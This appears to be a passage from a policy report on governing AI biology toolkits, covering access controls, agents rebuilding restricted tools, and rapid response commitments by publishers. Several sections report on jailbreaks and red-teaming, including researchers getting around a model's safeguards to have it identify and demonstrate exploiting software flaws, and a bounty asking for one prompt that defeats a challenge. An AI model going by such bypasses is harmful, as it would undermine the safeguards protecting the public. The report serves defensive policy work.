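This is one academic's judgement, but journals and funders create similar pressure. Carter and Butchello found that most journals and many funders require researchers to make data and tools openly available when they publish. Several of their interviewees had to negotiate with publishers over what they could hold back. The framework's recommendations address the cost of managing access better than the lack of credit for it. Under them, funders would provide free or cheap computing to developers who manage access properly, and would pay for shared platforms. Universities could help by counting a well-run managed service as a research output, and journals could accept it as a way to share a model.

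Affiliation checks can also disadvantage legitimate users, because they favour established, well-funded institutions over new organisations and those in poorer countries. OpenAI's academic plan, for example, covers only laboratories at American universities. Researchers elsewhere have to apply through an institution with a business agreement or, if their work is defensive, through Rosalind Biodefense. OpenAI has removed one obstacle by offering a workspace that it manages for qualified organisations without an Enterprise account.

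Some scientists may not want to identify themselves. One of Carter and Butchello's interviewees said that researchers might fear funding cuts or intimidation if others learned what they were studying. Foreign users might also not trust a platform run by the US government. Hosts can reduce these problems by collecting only the information they need and having a person review unusual applications, though human review makes the service more expensive.

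### Whether agents can rebuild a restricted tool

Restricting a biological model achieves less if an agent can make a substitute. *ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026) tested whether coding agents could do this, in work for the UK AI Security Institute and SecureBio. It gave the agents training data and either the abstract or the full text of a tool's published paper, then compared selected functions of their versions with the original.

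The agents reproduced selected functions of the two simpler tools, with some success from both open-weight and closed models. No agent clearly reproduced the most complex tool. Giving agents the full paper made only a small difference overall, so a developer can't assume that publishing less detail will stop others from reproducing a simple tool. Muthupandiyan and colleagues conclude that withholding a tool's code does not by itself ensure control over its capabilities.

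The study covered only three tools and tested a narrow part of each. Some agents may have reproduced published code from their training data, which would make rebuilding look easier than it would be for an unfamiliar tool. But the agents had limited computing power and time, and newer models may do better. The results weaken the case for spending heavily to restrict a simple tool that others can describe and train from public data. They do less to weaken the case for restricting a complex model, especially if its developer also has data that nobody else can get.

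The agents received the training data, so the study doesn't show what they could do without it. Turner describes a proposal in *Science* by Bloomfield, Black, Crook and colleagues to sort biological datasets into five levels, keeping most open and setting stricter access controls for the few that could give models the most worrying abilities. These controls might stay effective longer than keeping code secret, because an agent can write a program from a description but can't recover unpublished laboratory measurements in the same way. But they aren't permanent, and the Frontier Model Forum warns that further training may partly restore abilities that a developer tried to remove by filtering the data.

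### Which controls still matter when the toolkit is free

Once a toolkit is free, the remaining controls depend on how the user runs the chatbot and the biological model. The table shows who could refuse or log requests from four hypothetical users who have downloaded the same skills, assuming that anyone with an open-weight chatbot or a downloaded biological model runs it on a private computer.

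| Chatbot | Biological model | Chatbot provider can intervene | Model host can intervene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | Hosted | Yes | Yes |
| Closed | Downloaded | Yes | No |
| Open-weight | Hosted | No | Yes |
| Open-weight | Downloaded | No | No |

Monitoring by chatbot providers is still worthwhile because many people will keep using the best closed chatbots for difficult work. Monitoring would do less damage to research if providers relaxed their filters for scientists whose identity and purpose they had checked. Wintermute and colleagues similarly say that an open consumer assistant and a controlled service for verified scientists should not be held to the same standard. An institution's own settings also matter, but mostly for its staff.

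For the person in the last row, the important decision came earlier, when someone published the biological model. Nobody can add an access control to a model that people have already downloaded, and hiding its instructions would only make it less convenient to use. Screening DNA orders could still stop some harmful projects later.

Strict access control is therefore most useful for a new, high-risk biological model that outsiders can't easily rebuild. If the developer keeps the model on a hosted endpoint and checks users, everyone has to pass that check to use it, whichever chatbot they use. The developer can then publish the skill for that model with much less worry, because the skill is of little use without an approved key. The key protects very little if an equally capable model is already free to download.

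## Rapid response commitments

A rapid response commitment is a publisher's public promise to assess a reported concern about a released toolkit and act on it within a short, stated time. It gives a developer who relies on an event threshold a procedure to follow when the event happens.

Outsiders can check such a promise only if it includes five things:

1. a reporting channel that anyone can find and use
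2. a named decision-maker, at least by job title, who can withdraw a release
3. a deadline for answering the report and for a first decision
4. a list of possible actions, such as pausing a hosted endpoint or removing a skill
5. public notice of what the publisher did, even if it decided to do nothing

A publisher that sets no deadline for responding can spend three months "looking into" a report without breaking its promise. Unless it issues a public notice, outsiders can't tell whether it investigated the report or ignored it.

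General promises to be responsible lack most of these elements. For example, Google DeepMind's statement on bioresilience commits the company to working "openly and collaboratively" but gives no deadline and no channel for reporting a concern about a tool. Its "Respond" section covers disease outbreaks, for which Isomorphic Labs has set up a unit to design treatments quickly.

Pre-release review also differs from rapid response. The developer reviews the toolkit before anyone else has a copy, using what it knows at the time, whereas it responds after release, when it knows more but may have less control over the toolkit.

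### What toolkit publishers have promised

Publishers have made very few rapid response commitments for their free toolkits. NVIDIA, OpenAI and Anthropic do not explain in their launch announcements how they would handle a report that their skills or connectors had made biological misuse easier.

On its GitHub page for biology software, NVIDIA says that, unless otherwise noted, the code is "provided as-is and is not actively maintained." Research groups often use such wording to avoid fixing bugs forever, but it is close to the opposite of a response commitment. NVIDIA's *Report a Security Vulnerability* does offer a web form and an email address for reporting security flaws, and asks people not to post them publicly. Someone worried about what a skill helps people do could write to the same address, but the security team might not consider handling the report its job.

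OpenAI's general safety bug bounty pays people for reporting problems but excludes jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safeguards. It handles biology in separate private campaigns that researchers apply to join. The general programme may accept other flaws that lead directly to harm and have a clear fix. A report that a free plugin makes a worrying task easier might or might not qualify.

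David Baker's institute at the University of Washington publishes some of the best-known protein-design tools. Its page *Responsible AI in Protein Science* gives a general email address for people who want to work with the institute on biosecurity, which is more an invitation to partners than a channel for complaints. It is unclear whether Biomni's developers or Arc Institute, the non-profit research organisation behind the Evo 2 genome model, have made a rapid response commitment. A small project can put its policy in a repository file that few outsiders read.

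The *Biosecurity Statements Repository*, a catalogue of what developers of biological AI tools have said and done about misuse, lists four actions by AlphaFold 3's developers: acknowledging the dual-use risk, bringing in experts, running evaluations and consulting the community. These are useful, but a developer can finish all four before release and still have no plan for problems found afterwards.

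### The protein-design commitments of 2024

In 2024, before the current toolkits existed, protein designers made the best-known public promises in this field. The promises grew out of an AI safety summit that Baker's institute held in October 2023. According to UW Medicine's *Protein designers join call for responsible AI development*, more than 100 senior scientists from more than 20 countries pledged to "refrain from research that is likely to cause overall harm."

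GeekWire reported that the statement asked researchers to review the safety of new protein-design models before releasing them, publish reports on their research practices, and support the screening of DNA orders. The signatories used the phrase "rapid response" to describe how they wanted AI to help with pandemics, not to promise that they would withdraw a model quickly.

The follow-up work focused mainly on screening and risk assessment. Several organisations restated their support for the commitments at a January 2025 meeting of scientists and policymakers, described in Rosetta Commons' *Biodesign in Focus* (2025). A workshop followed the next day. *Responsible Biodesign Workshop* recommends, among other steps, making DNA screening more resistant to AI-designed sequences and weighing the risks and benefits of new design capabilities. Neither step would give users a place to report problems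 with a tool that is already public.

### OpenAI's arrangements for ChatGPT agent

The clearest response arrangements cover chatbots. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes a "rapid remediation protocol" for flaws found after launch. OpenAI looks for these flaws on social media, in users' conversations and through a biology bug bounty. A dedicated team checks whether a flaw is reproducible and whether the automated safeguards missed it. The team can then patch those safeguards, change the policy and the safety tests, or request that the model be retrained.

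The protocol therefore has a responsible team and a list of actions, but OpenAI set no deadline and did not promise to tell the public what it had fixed. OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) was also narrow. It invited applications from specialists in security, AI testing, or chemical and biological risk, and asked them to find one prompt that would defeat all ten levels of a challenge.

Teran, in *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*, praised the arrangements but wrote that the real test would be how they performed in practice, including how quickly OpenAI could detect and stop attempted misuse. That September, OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reported that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had found two security flaws in ChatGPT agent that could have let a skilled attacker take over the computer systems it was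 using. OpenAI fixed them within one business day.

Work on the biology safeguards took longer. The UK AI Security Institute began testing them in May 2025 and continued through the releases of ChatGPT agent in July and GPT-5 in August. It met OpenAI's staff about once a week and sent more than a dozen detailed reports. OpenAI responded to these by changing the product, changing how it enforced its policies, or retraining its filters. The institute judged the safeguards much stronger by the end.

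One business day is a poor guide to how fast a developer can deal with a biological concern, because a software flaw may have a single faulty part, while a filter that lets through too much usually needs several rounds of repair and testing. In both cases, though, OpenAI ran the product on its own computers, so it could apply a fix for all users without asking them to install anything.

### The patch for DNA screening software

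In late 2023, Microsoft researchers began studying whether AI design tools could produce sequences that screening software would miss, and found that the tools could. They treated the problem as a "zero-day", the security industry's term for a flaw that nobody has had time to fix, and led a repair that had to reach software run by many organisations.

According to Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project*, the team first had to decide whom to tell. It reasoned that anyone with the tools and expertise to repeat the experiment within a few hours was already close enough to the problem to include. The team grew to 12 contributors from eight organisations, including DNA suppliers and makers of screening software. It borrowed its procedure from computer emergency response teams, which coordinate repairs to serious software flaws.

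Microsoft's *Researchers find — and help fix — a hidden biosecurity threat* says the group worked in confidence for 10 months to develop and distribute a patch. The group published its findings in *Science* in October 2025. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* says the team delayed disclosure until the protective measures were "in place and widely adopted." IBBIS controls access to the sensitive data. Microsoft gave it an endowment to keep that service running, and the arrangement provides for another organisation to take over if IBBIS closes. University toolkits could use a similar provision, because the students who maintain them eventually graduate.

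Microsoft's *Strengthening biosecurity in the era of AI* (June 2026) described the project as following a familiar cybersecurity model of "responsible disclosure, red teaming, and rapid deployment of fixes." Ten months is quick for an international repair that began with no established procedure, but much too slow for a toolkit that people can download in seconds. Two of the four patched programs also needed further upgrades when Wittmann and colleagues gave them a harder test.

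The precedent also depends on users wanting the patch. DNA suppliers wanted it because it improved their screening, but when a publisher removes a worrying function from a skill, a person planning harm has every reason to refuse the update. Secrecy is also less useful for toolkits. It protected DNA suppliers until they had installed the fix, but nobody can install a fix on a copy whose owner wants to keep the old version.

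### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

A US government action in June 2026 showed how quickly a provider can stop a hosted system. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, along with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for a small group of trusted partners. On June 12, the government placed export controls on both.

The government order that led to Fable 5's suspension covered only foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company cut off all users because it could not reliably check nationality in real time. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's statement from the day of the order, which says that the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time and that the company had to disable Fable 5 and a second model "abruptly." Anthropic's other models stayed available.

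Fable 5 returned on July 1, after 19 days. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) described the result as a fragile truce. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, cooperate on protocols for future models and report malicious activity. He added that the department could reimpose the restrictions.

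The concern was about cybersecurity, not biology. Amazon researchers had got around Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify software flaws and, in one case, show how to exploit one. Anthropic said that every model it later tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. If so, the bypass let users do almost nothing they couldn't already do with existing tools. Anthropic was judging its own product, although it says that CAISI also tested the safeguards and agreed that they were very strong.

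A provider can therefore shut down a hosted system within hours, possibly before anyone has properly weighed the evidence. Acting this early is easier to accept because the provider can restore the system later. The shutdown still disrupted service for every user, and *Five Things* (2026), a biosecurity newsletter, objected to a government body making "enforceable ad-hoc decisions." Some European lawmakers called Washington's power over the model a "kill switch."

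The suspension did nothing to toolkits. NVIDIA published its skills while Fable 5 was still offline, and people could use them with other chatbots.

A provider can also loosen a hosted system's safeguards for everyone. *Five Things* describes unsuccessful attempts in early July to get Fable 5 to do anything remotely related to biology. On August 7, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced an update that cut the number of biology questions diverted to a weaker model by about 85% in the company's tests.

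After the suspension, Anthropic also made response commitments. It proposed scoring each jailbreak on how far it takes a user beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. For the most severe class, Anthropic promised to "immediately begin deploying preliminary mitigations" once it has confirmed the severity. The table compares these commitments with OpenAI's.

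| Element | OpenAI: biology flaws in ChatGPT agent | Anthropic: cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting channel | Bounty for selected researchers, plus OpenAI's own monitoring | Programme for security researchers; a team to watch key channels day and night |
| Decision-maker | Rapid remediation team | Not named |
| Deadline | None | "Immediately" after confirmation for the worst cases, with no limit in hours |
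| Possible actions | Patches, policy changes, retraining | Preliminary mitigations, then new safeguards |
| Public notice | None promised | Notice to the government; none promised to the public |

Neither company meets all five conditions, and neither arrangement covers a free toolkit. Under Anthropic's wording, the response period starts only when the company has confirmed how severe a jailbreak is, and it sets no limit on how long that may take. A toolkit publisher could reuse the four scores, particularly the comparison with existing tools, but should add a deadline for scoring.

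### What a publisher can still withdraw

A quick response can achieve more at some layers than at others. The times below are rough estimates for a publisher that has prepared in advance.

| Layer | What its publisher or provider can do | How fast | What users still have |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | Closed: suspend it, block accounts or add a filter. Open-weight: remove the download page | Hours to suspend; days or weeks for a good filter | Saved answers and other chatbots; with an open-weight model, the whole model |
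| Instructions | Correct or delete the skill | Minutes | Every copy, including altered ones |
| Biological model | Hosted: pause it or limit its functions. Downloadable: remove the page | Minutes to hours | Saved designs; with a downloaded model, the whole model |
| Computers | Revoke keys to its own servers | Minutes | Their own machines and those they rent elsewhere |
| Data and connectors | Shut down the connector's server | Minutes to hours | Downloaded records, and the public database itself |

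Instructions are the quickest layer to delete, but deleting them achieves the least because copies spread, even when a project is fairly specialised. GitHub users had made 73 forks, or linked copies, of Proteina-Complexa, NVIDIA's model for designing proteins that bind to a target. Deleting a public repository does not delete its forks, and the count of 73 excludes ordinary downloads.

The table also shows why a toolkit publisher often needs help. A university group that publishes only skills controls one row, while the chatbot, the biological model and the databases belong to other organisations. The group's response plan should list whom to call at each organisation, because a chatbot provider or a model host may be able to stop what the group can't.

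### A concern reported on day 30

Suppose a small company publishes a set of skills for designing laundry enzymes. It also publishes a small design model that anyone can download and offers a larger one through a hosted endpoint. People download the package 200 times a day, so after 30 days there are 6,000 copies.

At 9 a.m. on day 30, a chemist reports that an agent following one of the skills can get both models to design a much wider range of proteins than the company tested. The company's head of research, whom its policy names as the decision-maker, reads the report that morning and pauses the hosted model. The pause is easy to reverse, so the company doesn't need to be sure the report is right before acting.

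By the next morning, two engineers have reproduced the result. The company deletes the skill and the small model from its public page, where downloads have reached 6,200. On day 33, it contacts the main chatbot providers and the websites that have republished the package. One provider adds a filter, and most of the websites delete their copies. On day 37, the company publishes a short notice of what it withdrew and when, leaving out how to reproduce the problem. Two weeks later, the hosted model returns with checks on who may use it.

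The company has kept every part of a good commitment and controls its hosted model. But if 90% of the people who downloaded the package delete it when asked, 620 copies remain. Most of the people who keep it will never have seen the notice, but anyone who wanted the package for a harmful purpose will also keep it and can still run the small model in private.

Acting within a day instead of a week made only a modest difference. With a week's delay, there would have been 7,400 copies instead of 6,200, so the faster response prevented 16% of them. Noticing the problem sooner would have achieved more:

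*copies at withdrawal = downloads per day × (days until someone reports the problem + days until the publisher acts)*

If the chemist had reported the problem on day 10 and the company had taken a week to act, there would have been 3,400 copies, just over half as many. Downloads of real packages probably peak soon after launch, so the last few days matter even less. A publisher should therefore put at least as much effort into finding problems early, for example by paying outside testers in the first week, as into shortening its response deadline.

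Withdrawing the package is still worthwhile. At 200 downloads a day, it would have been downloaded 73,000 times within a year, and many people would not bother to look for it elsewhere once it had disappeared from its official page. Withdrawal helps most against casual users, since a determined person needs to find only one copy.

The public notice also carries a risk, because it reveals that the old version can do something interesting. The company reduced that risk by first removing the copies it could reach and then leaving the details out of the notice. Without a notice, thousands of legitimate users would have had no reason to delete their copies.

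### Whether a quick response can replace caution

Some developers would like to publish first and fix problems as they arise. Testing before release always misses something. CAISI, for instance, had early access to ChatGPT agent but found the two flaws in continued testing that included the released product. Real users also try things that no tester thinks of, and a developer who waited for certainty would never publish anything.

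This approach is reasonable for a fully hosted system, which the provider can stop and later restore. But the provider can't recall an answer or a design that a user has already saved, so a hosted model that could do serious harm in a single session needs testing before release.

Rapid response fails for a downloadable component because the publisher can't take back copies and can't see private use. It may never learn of a problem, or may first hear of one from the police or a hospital. A commitment to act within 24 hours of a report gives no protection during the months before anyone makes one.

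A publisher can rely on rapid response in place of some caution before release if the copies people keep after a fix or withdrawal would add little risk. It can safely correct a database-search skill after release, but a new design model that anyone can download needs a full review first.

A publisher can also delay releasing models for download, which is irreversible. If the laundry-enzyme company had offered both models only through its own servers for the first 60 days, the chemist's report would have arrived before anyone had a copy of either. The skills would have spread anyway, but they are of little use without a model to run. Private users would have had to wait two months, and the delay would have helped only if enough people used the hosted version to find the problem.

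Small publishers will struggle to offer any of this alone. A three-person laboratory can't monitor an inbox overnight, and a modest commitment, such as a first decision within five working days, is better than one it can't keep. A shared emergency team, like the ones whose methods Microsoft borrowed, could receive reports for many small projects and keep an up-to-date list of contacts at the chatbot companies and model hosts. It would still need each publisher's permission in advance to take a package down, because the only person with the password may be away when a report arrives.
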